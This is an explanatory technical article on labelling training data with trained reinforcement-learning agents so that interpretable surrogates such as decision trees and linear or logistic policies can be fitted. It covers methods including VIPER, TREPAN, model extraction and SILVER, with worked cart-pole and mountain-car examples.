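# Labelling training data with a trained reinforcement learning agent to fit interpretable surrogate policies

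## Trained agents, surrogate policies and the data that links them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Deep reinforcement learning stores the resulting behaviour in a neural network. Such networks can control robots and play video games well, but they consist of thousands of numbers that a person can't read as rules. One remedy is to fit a much simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the network's choices, and to read that instead. The tree learns from examples, each of which pairs a situation with a label naming the action to take there. Both the situations and the labels need a source. In RL-guided labelling, the labels come from the trained network.

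### States, actions and returns in cart-pole

The usual toy problem is cart-pole. A hinge without a motor joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and a controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The *state* is what the controller observes at one moment. Here it consists of four numbers, or *features*: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and how fast the pole is turning. The two *actions* are push left and push right. The *reward* is 1 for every time step. An *episode*, meaning one attempt, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart gets 2.4 units from the centre (*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). It also ends at a time limit, which *Natural Gradient Deep Q-learning* (2018) gives as 200 steps in CartPole-v0 and 500 in CartPole-v1, the two common versions.

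A *trajectory* is the record of an episode, $s_0, a_0, r_1, s_1, a_1, r_2, \dots$, with states, actions and rewards in order. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects in an episode. In CartPole-v1 it equals the number of steps survived and cannot exceed 500. (Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$, where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes early rewards count for more.)

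A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy $\pi(s)$ gives one action for each state. A stochastic policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives each action a probability, such as 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left, and samples one, so it can choose different actions on two visits to the same state. Here, "agent" means the trained policy to be explained, which papers also call the oracle, teacher, expert or original policy. The *surrogate* is a simpler policy that imitates the agent.

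The *action value*, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the agent afterwards. If the pole leans five degrees to the right and is still turning right, a push to the right might have a value of 400 further steps, because it brings the cart back under the pole, while a push to the left might have a value of 3. If the pole is upright and still, the two values might be 499 and 498, because the next push can correct the effect of this one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of the problem. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate these values and takes the action with the highest one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common training method, adjusts the action probabilities directly.

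### Why a network is hard to read

In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) used standard neural policies with two layers of 64 units, which have 4,610 parameters on cart-pole. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) trained a cart-pole DQN for comparison, with more than 30,000 parameters.

Anyone with the file can print every number in it, but no single number corresponds to anything about the pole. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all four features and applies a nonlinear function to it. Each unit in the second layer then combines all 64 results, and the action depends on all of these units. To learn at which angles the network pushes left, a person more or less has to test different angles.

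### Trees, linear models and logistic models as policies

A decision-tree policy is a chain of yes-or-no questions. In the definition that Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, give, every inner node of a binary tree holds a test on the state and every leaf holds an action. Reading starts at the root: if the test is true, go to the left child, otherwise to the right child, and repeat until a leaf names the action. Here is a complete tree for cart-pole, with angles in radians and negative values to the left:

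```
if pole angle <= -0.02:              push left
else if turning speed <= -0.30:      push left
else:                                push right
```

This is a rule from Shahnazari and colleagues, rewritten as a tree. They report that it earned the full return of 500 in their test episodes, although it ignores the cart's position and velocity. They found it by an evolutionary search that did not use a neural network, so it is not a surrogate for another policy. It shows that cart-pole has at least one very short good policy, but not whether a particular agent's behaviour can be written in three lines.

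A linear policy adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. A hand-written example in *CDT* (2020) pushes right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$ and left otherwise, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ its turning speed. This policy and the tree above are both sensible and easy to read, but they can choose different actions. For a pole at 0.01 radians turning at −0.20, the sum is −0.17, so the linear policy pushes left, while the tree pushes right.

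Decision trees and linear rules disagree because they divide the state space differently. Each test in an ordinary tree uses one feature, so the tree can only split the space parallel to its axes, while a linear rule can split it at an angle. A tree has to approximate an angled boundary with a series of steps. *EVOTER* (2022) gives a one-line cart-pole rule that compares a multiple of the cart's velocity with a multiple of the pole's angle, and the tree drawn beside it as an approximation has four levels.

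Linear weights need some care in the reading. From a PPO agent on cart-pole, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fitted the surrogate

$$f = 0.508 + 0.892\,x + 5.57\,\dot{x} + 38.7\,\theta + 5.94\,\dot\theta,$$

with $x$ for the cart's position and $\dot{x}$ for its velocity. The 38.7 looks as if the angle decides nearly everything. But the episode is over once the angle passes 12 degrees, about 0.21 radians, so that term never contributes more than about 8, and a pole turning at one radian per second already contributes 6.

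With more than two actions, a single linear formula has a worse problem, because it treats action numbers as quantities when they are only labels. Qian and colleagues have the formula predict the action's number, then round it. In LunarLander, a game about landing a small spacecraft, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. A prediction midway between left and right is therefore 2, which fires the main engine. In RoadRunner, a chase game with 18 actions, their linear surrogates earned essentially no reward.

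A logistic model avoids this by computing one weighted sum $f_i$ for each action $i$. It then raises $e$ to each sum and divides by the total over all actions, which gives every action a probability $p_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_k \exp(f_k)}.$$

For one LunarLander state, Qian and colleagues work through the sums −1.93, 0.82, 0.50 and 0.62, which become probabilities of 0.03, 0.38, 0.28 and 0.31. The surrogate fires the left engine because 0.38 is the largest, and the reader can see from the other probabilities that the choice was close.

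How readable a surrogate policy is depends on its size as well as its model family. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distinguish the effort of working out the action for one state from the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can be easy to use for a single state, because a person follows only one path, but hopeless to read in full. The user studies they cite mostly favour trees over linear models and networks, but they also cite a warning that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. For a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts out hanging down, Vos and Verwer allowed the tree 32 leaves. They concede that it may be too large to interpret completely, though parts of it make sense on their own.

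### The direct and the indirect route

There are two ways to get a readable policy, which *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) calls direct and indirect, following *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021). The direct route is to pick a readable form and search for a good policy of that form in the environment itself. The indirect route is to train an unreadable agent with whatever algorithm works best, then convert it into a readable policy.

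Training a tree directly is hard. Neural networks improve through small changes to their weights, but a small change to a tree's threshold usually has no effect, until one flips the action for a whole block of states. Vos and Verwer avoid this problem by refitting the whole tree after each batch of experience, while Demirović and colleagues search through the possible trees. With $n$ tests in the tree, $|P|$ candidate tests and $|A|$ actions, the number of trees of one shape grows like $|P|^n \cdot |A|^{n+1}$. Three tests drawn from 100 candidates, with two actions, already give 16 million trees, so Demirović and colleagues put much of their work into ruling out trees without running them.

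Vos and Verwer also compared the direct and indirect routes, with trees of at most 16 leaves. For the indirect route they used VIPER, a 2018 algorithm that fits a tree to a DQN. On CartPole-v1, their directly trained trees averaged a return of 494 and the VIPER trees 367, while the DQNs that VIPER imitated averaged only 306. The difference between the VIPER trees and the DQNs means little, because there were only three training runs and both standard errors were above 100. In a small pursuit game, the DQN scored 0.19 and its tree 0.27, while the directly trained tree scored a perfect 1.00. VIPER did better on a slippery 12-by-12 grid maze, where the DQN performed well and its tree scored 0.62, against 0.15 for the directly trained tree.

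A surrogate tends to perform about as well as its agent, and a faithful surrogate of a bad agent should perform badly. Someone who just wants a good, readable controller therefore has reason to try training an interpretable policy directly as well. Direct training doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing agent, however high the resulting policy's return, because that policy isn't based on the agent.

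### From an agent to a table of examples

The second step of the indirect route needs no reinforcement learning. It is supervised learning, the ordinary business of fitting a model to examples with known answers. Kohler and colleagues describe imitation of an agent as turning the reinforcement learning task into a sequence of such problems. The data is a table $D$ of pairs $(x, a)$, where $x$ describes a state and $a$ is the label. Ideally the fitting program would find, within the chosen family $G$, the policy with the fewest mistakes on the table:

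$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,a) \in D} \mathbb{1}\{g(x) \neq a\}.$$

In practice, a tree learner uses a shortcut, which is to choose one split at a time. It tries every feature and many thresholds, keeps the split that leaves the labels on each side most uniform, then repeats this within each side until it reaches a size limit or the labels in each group all agree.

The fitting program gets all its information about the agent from the table. It does not interact with the cart or receive rewards, so it cannot distinguish a wrong push that drops the pole from a harmless one.

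There are two common ways to check the outcome. One is to put the surrogate in control and measure its return. The other is *fidelity*, the share of states, from a stated set, on which surrogate and agent choose the same action. Take the three-line tree as the surrogate and, since a real network would not fit on the page, let the linear rule $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$ stand in for the agent:

| State | Pole angle | Turning speed | Agent | Surrogate | Same? |
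|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | right | right | yes |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.40 | left | left | yes |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.20 | left | left | yes |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.05 | left | left | yes |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.30 | right | right | yes |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | right | right | yes |
| 7 | 0.01 | −0.20 | left | right | no |
| 8 | −0.10 | −0.50 | left | left | yes |
| 9 | −0.03 | 0.40 | right | left | no |
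| 10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | right | right | yes |

The two policies agree on eight of the ten states, so fidelity is 80%. Leaving out states 7 and 9 would raise it to 100% without changing either policy, and this dependence on the choice of states is one of several reasons the number can be misleading.

Building the training table requires choosing which states to include, which label to give each state, and which features should describe it in the surrogate's input. The sections below cover these choices in turn, starting with the labels.

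On cart-pole, the surrogate can use the same four numbers as the agent, so the choice of features is easy to overlook. On Atari video games, the agents of Qian and colleagues receive four stacked screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A tree that tested these numbers one at a time would be unreadable, so Qian and colleagues gave their surrogates 16 numbers that a neural network computed from the images. One of the resulting trees first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The test is easy to follow, but nobody can say what feature 13 measures, a limitation they acknowledge. Their LunarLander trees test descent speed and rotation instead, so a person can judge whether the tests are reasonable. Kohler and colleagues avoided pixels on Atari by using versions of the games that describe the objects on the screen.

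The agent's own trajectories are the obvious source of states, but they cover some situations poorly. A good cart-pole agent keeps the pole close to upright, so its trajectories contain thousands of states with the pole nearly upright and hardly any with it tilted ten degrees. This gives a tree fitted to them no examples of what to do once the pole is really falling. Alternatives include states that the surrogate reaches when it controls the cart, and a small selection of states near the border between two actions.

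Although a trained agent can supply an action for every state, researchers have labelled training data in different ways. Some use the action stored in the trajectory, some infer an action from groups of similar states, and others query the agent for its action in each state.

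## What a label from the agent is, and how it differs from a recorded action

To query the agent, choose a state $s$, run the agent's network on it, and store the output with a description of the state. If $x(s)$ stands for the features that the surrogate uses, the new row of the training table is

$$(x(s),\; y), \qquad y = \pi(s).$$

The agent needs the state in its own input format, which may differ from the surrogate's. On Atari, Qian and colleagues run the agent on the screen images but store its action with the 16 computed numbers. A query doesn't advance the environment, so the cart doesn't move and no reward arrives. The state can therefore come from any source, including a random number generator. The person doing the labelling must be able to run the network but doesn't need to know how it works internally.

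The name "RL-guided labeling" comes from *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), but the practice of querying an agent for labels is decades older. Qian and Zhao query the agent at a small set of states near the borders between actions. An earlier method instead inferred the labels from clusters of similar states.

### Four kinds of label

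An agent's network usually outputs more than a single action. A DQN outputs a value for each action, and a PPO agent outputs a probability for each, so whoever labels the data has to decide how much of this output to store. For example, an agent in a maze might give probability 0.45 to moving up, 0.42 to right, 0.12 to left and 0.01 to down (invented numbers).

| Label | Stored for this state | What it leaves out |
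|---|---|---|
| Single action | up | that right was nearly as likely |
| Action probabilities | 0.45, 0.42, 0.12, 0.01 | how much return depends on the choice |
| Action values | for instance 61.0, 60.8, 58.1, 40.3 | how often a stochastic agent takes each action |
| Set of near-equal actions | up or right | the order within the set and the size of all differences |

An ordinary classification tree accepts only a single action as the label for each state. A logistic model can fit probabilities, and a regression tree can fit probabilities or action values. Action values can also be used to weight the training data, so that the tree learner gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced VIPER, uses the logarithm of each probability in place of an action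 value when the agent outputs only probabilities.

A more informative label doesn't always give a better surrogate. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) fitted new networks to DQNs on four Atari games, changing only the kind of label and the error measure used with it. On Breakout, the agent scored 304, and the networks scored 103 when fitted to its action values, 236 when fitted to its single best action, and 288 when fitted to probabilities computed from the values. On Q\*bert, all three networks beat the agent and ranked in the same order. On Freeway and Pong, all three scored within 6% of the agent. The experiment compared labels only for networks with the same architecture as the agent. The ranking might differ for a readable surrogate such as a small tree.

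Action values did worst because the choice of action often depends on a tiny difference between large numbers. For the upright pole from earlier, the values are 499 and 498. A surrogate that predicts 490 and 491 picks the wrong action, with a squared error of $81 + 49 = 130$. One that predicts 470 and 469 picks the right action, but its squared error is 1,682, so minimising squared error favours the first surrogate.

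To get probabilities from a DQN, Rusu and colleagues used the logistic formula with a *temperature* $\tau$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(q_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(q_k/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.01.$$

At such a low temperature, two actions whose values differ by 0.01 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while two whose values differ by 0.1 get almost 1 and 0. The label therefore puts almost all the probability on one action in nearly all states, and divides it only when the best actions have very close values. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) also pairs states with the agent's action values and passes the values through this formula.

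If two actions are almost equally good, small errors in the agent's network determine which one becomes the single-action label, so the label can change from one state to the next without a meaningful change in how good the actions are. A tree will use splits to reproduce these changes.

When several actions are equally good in a state, labelling it with only one of them can make the learned rules more complicated than necessary. Set-valued labels avoid this by including all the best actions. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent walks to the top right corner and should avoid some mud in the middle. In most cells, up and right are equally good. When a standard rule learner, CN2, was given one of the best actions, chosen at random, for each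 cell, it produced a patchwork of rules for different parts of the grid. With both actions in the label, two rules were enough: go right until the edge, then go up. These rules don't account for the mud, and a later refinement step expanded them to seven rules that take the agent around it.

For agents with action probabilities, the set contains every action whose probability is at least 90% of the highest:

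$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \{a : \pi(a \mid s) \ge 0.9 \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\}.$$

In the maze example the threshold is $0.9 \times 0.45 = 0.405$, so up and right both qualify. The rule learner also needs a score that can handle several correct answers per state. Suppose there are $E$ states in total and a given action is acceptable in $P$ of them, while a candidate rule for that action covers $\hat{E}$ states, in $\hat{P}$ of which the action is acceptable. Coppens and colleagues score the rule by

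$$\frac{\hat{E}}{E} \left( \frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E} \right),$$

which is the share of states that the rule covers, times its advantage over applying the action everywhere. A rule that covers 40 of 100 states and is acceptable in 36 of them, for an action acceptable in 60 of the 100, gets $0.4 \times (0.9 - 0.6) = 0.12$.

Coppens and colleagues' larger test was a level of a Mario game with six actions. From 50 episodes of the agent's play, labelled with sets of actions, they mined ten rules. Seven of the ten rules select jumping, and the list earned little reward because Mario also has to move right to finish the level. They attribute this to approximations in the rule mining, but the labels may also have contributed. An agent that gives jumping and moving right similar probabilities will do some of each, but a rule can specify only one action, and under set labels, jumping every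 time counts as acceptable. To repair the rules, they ran the agent again, found the states where its action differed from the rules' and mined further rules with those states added. The refined list scored about as well as the agent over 50 episodes.

Building sets from probabilities also assumes that actions with similar probabilities are similarly good. Coppens and colleagues chose a training algorithm for which this roughly holds. They contrast it with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, whose probabilities reflect which actions happened to bring high returns during training.

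### When the recorded action is a different label

Trajectories already contain an action for every state, so querying the agent at a visited state is redundant if the agent is deterministic and acted without added noise, because the query returns exactly the recorded action. Qian and colleagues describe their data collection both as querying the policy at each visited state and as recording the action it takes there. These descriptions are equivalent for their DQN agents acting without random exploration. Their PPO and A2C agents learn action probabilities, and for those the two descriptions match only if the agent takes its most probable action instead of sampling.

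An agent that samples its actions might, in a certain state, push left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. After 100 visits to that state, the record holds about 60 pushes left and 40 right, give or take five. Asking the agent for its most probable action on each visit gives 100 lefts. Asking for its probabilities gives 0.6 and 0.4 every time, so one query is enough.

In cart-pole, exactly the same state rarely occurs twice, so the record has one sampled action per state, and with probability 0.4 that action is a push to the right. A tree averages over similar states, which helps if there are many of them. If a leaf holds 101 such states, "right" will be the majority action only about 2% of the time. With 25 states the figure is 15%, and with five it is 32%. The mixed labels can also keep the tree growing, because the tree learner searches for splits that separate left from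 right, and among a handful of states it will usually find one by chance.

Exploration has a similar effect. While a DQN trains, the training program usually picks a random action in some steps, say 10%, instead of the action with the highest value. With two actions, half of the random picks match the agent's choice anyway, so about 5% of the recorded actions differ from it.

A *replay buffer*, the store of past experience that a DQN learns from, can contain actions from much earlier in training, when the network had different weights and probably played worse. These actions accurately record what the agent did then, but the current agent might choose differently in the same states. The states are still useful because the current agent can label them again. *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this by drawing states from the buffer and fitting a second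 network to the action values that the first network now computes for them.

A state that the agent never visited has no recorded action, so methods such as DAgger, which collect states by putting the surrogate in control, have to query the agent for labels.

A query can happen while the agent is still playing. Rusu and colleagues saved the DQN's full list of action values for each screen during play. The stored data is a record in the everyday sense, but the labels count as queried here because they are the agent's outputs.

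The right label depends on how the agent behaves in use. If it always takes the action with the highest value or probability, even if it sampled during training, that single action describes its behaviour completely, and sampled or exploratory actions only add noise. If the agent still samples in use, the right label is its action probabilities. For example, if an agent plays rock only slightly more often than paper or scissors, labels that keep only the top action would produce a surrogate that always plays rock, which any opponent could beat.

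*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual error measures for these two cases. For deterministic policies whose output is a list of numbers, it is the squared difference between the outputs. For stochastic policies it is more often the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the agent's probabilities $p_i$ with the surrogate's probabilities $g_i$:

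$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{g_i}.$$

When the agent's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a surrogate with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.02, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.31. The divergence is zero only if the surrogate's probabilities match the agent's exactly.

When an agent samples its actions, the recorded actions are draws from its own action distribution, so they are a valid target for the surrogate. If the record for one state holds 60 lefts and 40 rights, a logistic model fitted to it will predict left with probability 0.6. With enough data, recorded actions and queried probabilities lead to the same fit, but querying needs far fewer states. A surrogate that can output only one action per state fits such an agent less well, whichever labels it is trained on. The best it can do in this state is always push left, which matches the agent's sampled action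 60% of the time.

### TREPAN and the shortage of data deep in a tree

Researchers first used queries of this sort on classifiers. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. The networks performed tasks such as diagnosing heart disease, which involved no environment or reward.

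The learner queries the network because every split in a decision tree divides the data, leaving fewer examples for choosing the tests at deeper nodes. The heart-disease data covered 303 patients, of whom about 273 were available for training in each round of cross-validation. After three levels of even splits, each node would have about 34 patients for choosing the next test. By querying the network, the learner can add more labelled examples to these.

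TREPAN first replaces the true label of every training example with the network's output. It then expands the tree one node at a time, starting where expansion could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. Craven and Shavlik measure this as the share of examples that reach the node times the rate at which tree and network disagree there. TREPAN needs at least 1,000 examples at a node before it chooses a test. If the training data supplies fewer, it generates more by drawing each feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to all the tests on the path from the root, and the network labels them. TREPAN also queries the network to decide when to stop, making a node a leaf once enough labelled examples show, with high confidence, that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. A test can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold",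 and the experiments allowed at most 15 tests per tree.

The comparison was with C4.5, a standard tree learner trained on the true labels.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
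| Voting in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's advantage was statistically significant on every data set except promoters. Its trees also had fewer tests, especially on protein coding (10 against 155), although each TREPAN test can be longer. A third learner used the same "at least two of three" tests but trained on the true labels. It also did worse than TREPAN on all four data sets, so the richer tests don't explain the gain.

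However, unlike both competitors, TREPAN takes its labels from the network and uses extra examples, so we can't use the accuracy figures to separate the effects of these two differences.

### Sampling new states for each node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, grow a decision tree with one-feature tests, using the black box to label new inputs. They apply the method to control policies as well as classifiers. Their baseline, the standard tree learner CART, is trained only on the original inputs. The black box labels the data for both trees, so any difference between them has to come from the new inputs or from how the algorithm uses them.

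The algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the original inputs. Within each component $j$ of the mixture the features are independent, and each has its own mean and standard deviation. The tests on the path to a node confine each feature $x_i$ to an interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$. To draw an input for that node, the program picks a component with probability proportional to

$$w_j \prod_i P_j(s_i \le x_i \le t_i),$$

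where $w_j$ is the component's overall weight and $P_j(s_i \le x_i \le t_i)$ is the chance that a value drawn from its Gaussian for feature $i$ falls inside the interval. The product is just the probability that an input from component $j$ would reach the node. The program then draws each feature from the part of its Gaussian that lies inside the interval, and the black box labels the result.

The simpler alternative is to draw inputs from the whole distribution and throw away those that don't reach the node. If a node requires a pole angle more than two standard deviations to the right of the mean, only about 1 draw in 44 is usable, so getting 200 usable inputs takes nearly 9,000 draws, and each further test increases that number. Born-again trees, an older method, work this way. On a diabetes-risk classifier, Bastani and colleagues ran both algorithms ten times and measured how often two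 trees from the same algorithm had identical tests at the same place. With 20,000 samples, the share was 0.67 for their algorithm and 0.25 for born-again trees. This matters for readability too, because an explanation that changes whenever someone reruns the program is hard to trust.

As the number of samples per node grows, the tree provably converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data, provided the input distribution is bounded and continuous and no splits are exactly tied. The proof doesn't establish how close this limiting tree is to the black box, since a 31-node tree may be too small to imitate a complicated policy however much data it gets.

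The workshop version, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), reports returns for cart-pole. The experiment started from 100 training states and a policy with the maximum return of 200, and limited both trees to 31 nodes. The tree trained with newly sampled states had a return of 190.0, and the CART tree had 35.6. Their fidelity on test states was much closer, at 86.8% and 83.8%. In the longer paper, the gain in fidelity was smaller on mountain car, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill (81.3% against 78.6%), and larger on a pendulum task, where the squared error fell from 1.66 to 0.56.

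The cart-pole gap is large, but 100 states is very little data. A full episode has 200, and a simulator can produce thousands of episodes. The experiment shows that queried states help a lot when recorded states are scarce, but not how CART would have done with many recorded states.

The workshop paper also gives a seven-node tree with a return of 152.3. The tree pushes right exactly when the pole's turning speed is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. It is nearly the same as the three-line tree of Shahnazari and colleagues, except for the angle threshold.

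If the agent labels made-up states, the tree may use its few splits on situations that never arise, because the network gives an output for any state. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can combine values that never occur together. The Gaussian mixture reduces this problem but does not remove it. In cart-pole, the cart's position and velocity are strongly correlated because the simulation always starts from about the same place. The tree in the longer paper depended on the cart's position, although the best action in principle does not. Bastani and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to use position and velocity interchangeably, and they warn that the policy may fail from other starting positions. A query there would still return the action the policy takes, even when that action is a mistake.

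## Labels inferred from clusters and labels asked of the agent

SILVER (Shapley value-based Interpretable policy Via Explanation Regression) infers the agent's action in each state from explanations, although the obvious way to find the action is to query the agent. It calculates how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice in each state, groups states with similar contributions, and assumes that each group corresponds to one action. Li and colleagues developed SILVER and tested it on two small problems with two actions each, and Qian and Zhao extended it in 2025.

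### Shapley values for a policy

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. Imagine the players joining the team one at a time, in random order. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which the earnings rise when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

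Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $C$ is a group without player $i$, and $v(C)$ is what that group earns on its own. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ join before $i$.

To explain a policy, Li and colleagues treat the features as players and the agent's action number as the earnings, with 0 for left and 1 for right. A network can't run on a state with missing features, so $v(C)$ has to be an average. Take all states that share the known feature values $s_C$, weight them by how often the agent visits them, and average the agent's actions:

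$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s').$$

This is the agent's mean action over all the states it visits when no features are known, and its action in the given state when all of them are. Weighting by visits excludes combinations of features that never occur. If the agent outputs probabilities, the same formula averages the probability of one chosen action, such as pushing right.

Suppose a simplified cart-pole has only two features, the pole's angle and its turning speed, and the agent pushes right in the state we want to explain (all numbers are invented). The agent pushes right in 40% of all states, in 70% of the states with this angle and in 90% of the states with this turning speed. Adding the angle first raises this share from 0.4 to 0.7, and adding the speed then raises it to 1. If the speed is added first, it contributes 0.5 and the angle contributes the remaining 0.1. The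 angle's Shapley value is therefore $(0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2$, and the speed's is $(0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4$. The *Shapley vector* of this state is $(0.2, 0.4)$.

An exact calculation needs $v$ for every subset of the features, which is 16 averages per state for cart-pole's four features and 65,536 for 16 features. When there are many features, programs such as SHAP therefore only estimate the values.

### From Shapley vectors to a rule

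Li and colleagues trained three agents on cart-pole, using DQN, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic, which like PPO adjusts action probabilities directly). They sampled states from 100 trajectories of each agent, computed a Shapley vector $\Phi_s$ for every sampled state, and stored the vector with its state. The method then has four steps:

1. Sort the Shapley vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. The K-means algorithm does this by assigning each vector to the nearest of $k$ provisional centres, moving each centre $\mu_i$ to the mean of its vectors, and repeating. It tries to make the total squared distance between vectors and their centres, $\sum_i \sum_{\Phi_s \in A_i} \|\Phi_s - \mu_i\|^2$, as small as possible, where $A_i$ is the $i$-th cluster.
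2. Find vectors that are about equally far from two centres.
3. Look up the states stored with these vectors. These are the boundary points. Li and colleagues call this step the inverse Shapley value problem, but nothing has to be inverted, because every vector is already stored next to its state.
4. Fit a flat surface through the boundary points by linear regression. One side of the surface gets one action and the other side gets the other.

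For the DQN on cart-pole, this produced

$$f = -0.5\,x - 0.687\,\dot{x} - 1.09\,\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018,$$

and the surrogate pushes left if $f > 0$ and right otherwise. With the cart at rest in the centre and the pole at 0.05 radians, turning at 0.10, $f$ is −0.17, so the surrogate pushes right, towards the side the pole is falling to.

All six rules that Li and colleagues report, three for each problem, have a weight of −1 on the last feature. Regressing the last feature on the others, using the boundary points, would produce rules of this form. If that is how they fitted the rules, the regression used no action labels. The clusters supply the labels afterwards, by determining which side of the surface means "left".

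Such a regression needs at least four boundary points on cart-pole, because it fits three weights and a constant. The algorithm as written keeps one boundary point for each pair of actions, and cart-pole has only one pair. Li and colleagues must have kept more, since the plots show several, but they don't give the number or say how close to equal the two distances had to be.

They tested each surrogate and its agent for 10 episodes. On cart-pole, all three surrogates earned the full return of 500. In mountain car, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top, the PPO and A2C surrogates did better than their agents, and the DQN surrogate did slightly worse. All three surrogates' returns also varied much less between episodes than their agents' returns did.

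These results are weak evidence that the clusters identify the actions correctly. Ten episodes is a small sample, and a perfect score on cart-pole is easy to get. Even the three-line tree that ignores the cart gets one. A surrogate could disagree with its agent in many states and still score 500.

Two of the mountain-car rules also can't be right as printed. The DQN's rule, $f = 0.013x - \dot{x} + 0.0033$, makes sense. Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, it pushes left if the car is already rolling left faster than about 0.003 and right otherwise, which rocks the car up the hill. The rule for PPO is $f = 0.35x - \dot{x} - 0.3$. In the standard simulator the position stays between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, so $f$ is at most $0.21 + 0.07 - 0.3 = -0.02$, and the rule always pushes right. The A2C rule, $f = 0.003x - \dot{x} - 0.12$, also always pushes right.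 A car that is only pushed right never gets out of the valley, yet Li and colleagues report that both surrogates beat their agents. Perhaps they rescaled the inputs for these two agents, or the constants are misprints.

### The sum of a Shapley vector gives the action

In the two-feature example, the Shapley values add up to $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, which is the action number 1 minus the mean action number 0.4. This always holds. Whatever the order in which the features join, their contributions together take the average from its value with no features to its value with all of them. So

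$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = \pi(s) - \bar{a},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the agent's mean action number. If the mean is 0.4, the Shapley values of every state in which the agent pushes left add up to −0.4, and those of every state in which it pushes right add up to 0.6. Anyone who has the vectors can read off the actions by addition. This isn't surprising, because the agent's action in the state is one of the numbers that go into the calculation.

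K-means can lose this information, because it looks at the distances between vectors and not at their sums. Here are four states of a two-feature agent with the same mean of 0.4 (again invented):

| State | Agent's action | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | left | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| C | right | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | right | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

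Grouping the states by action, A with B and C with D, gives a total squared distance of 1.28 from the cluster centres. Grouping A with C and B with D gives 0.50, so K-means selects the second grouping. Feature 2 favoured right in A and C, and feature 1 favoured right in B and D. Each cluster contains one state with the action left and one with the action right, so neither cluster corresponds to a single action.

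How often this happens depends on how spread out the vectors are. The left vectors all lie on one flat surface and the right vectors on a parallel one. The distance between the surfaces is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so it is 0.5 for four features and 0.25 for 16. If the agent pushes left for many different reasons, the left vectors can easily be further from each other than the two surfaces are, and K-means will tend to split them by reason.

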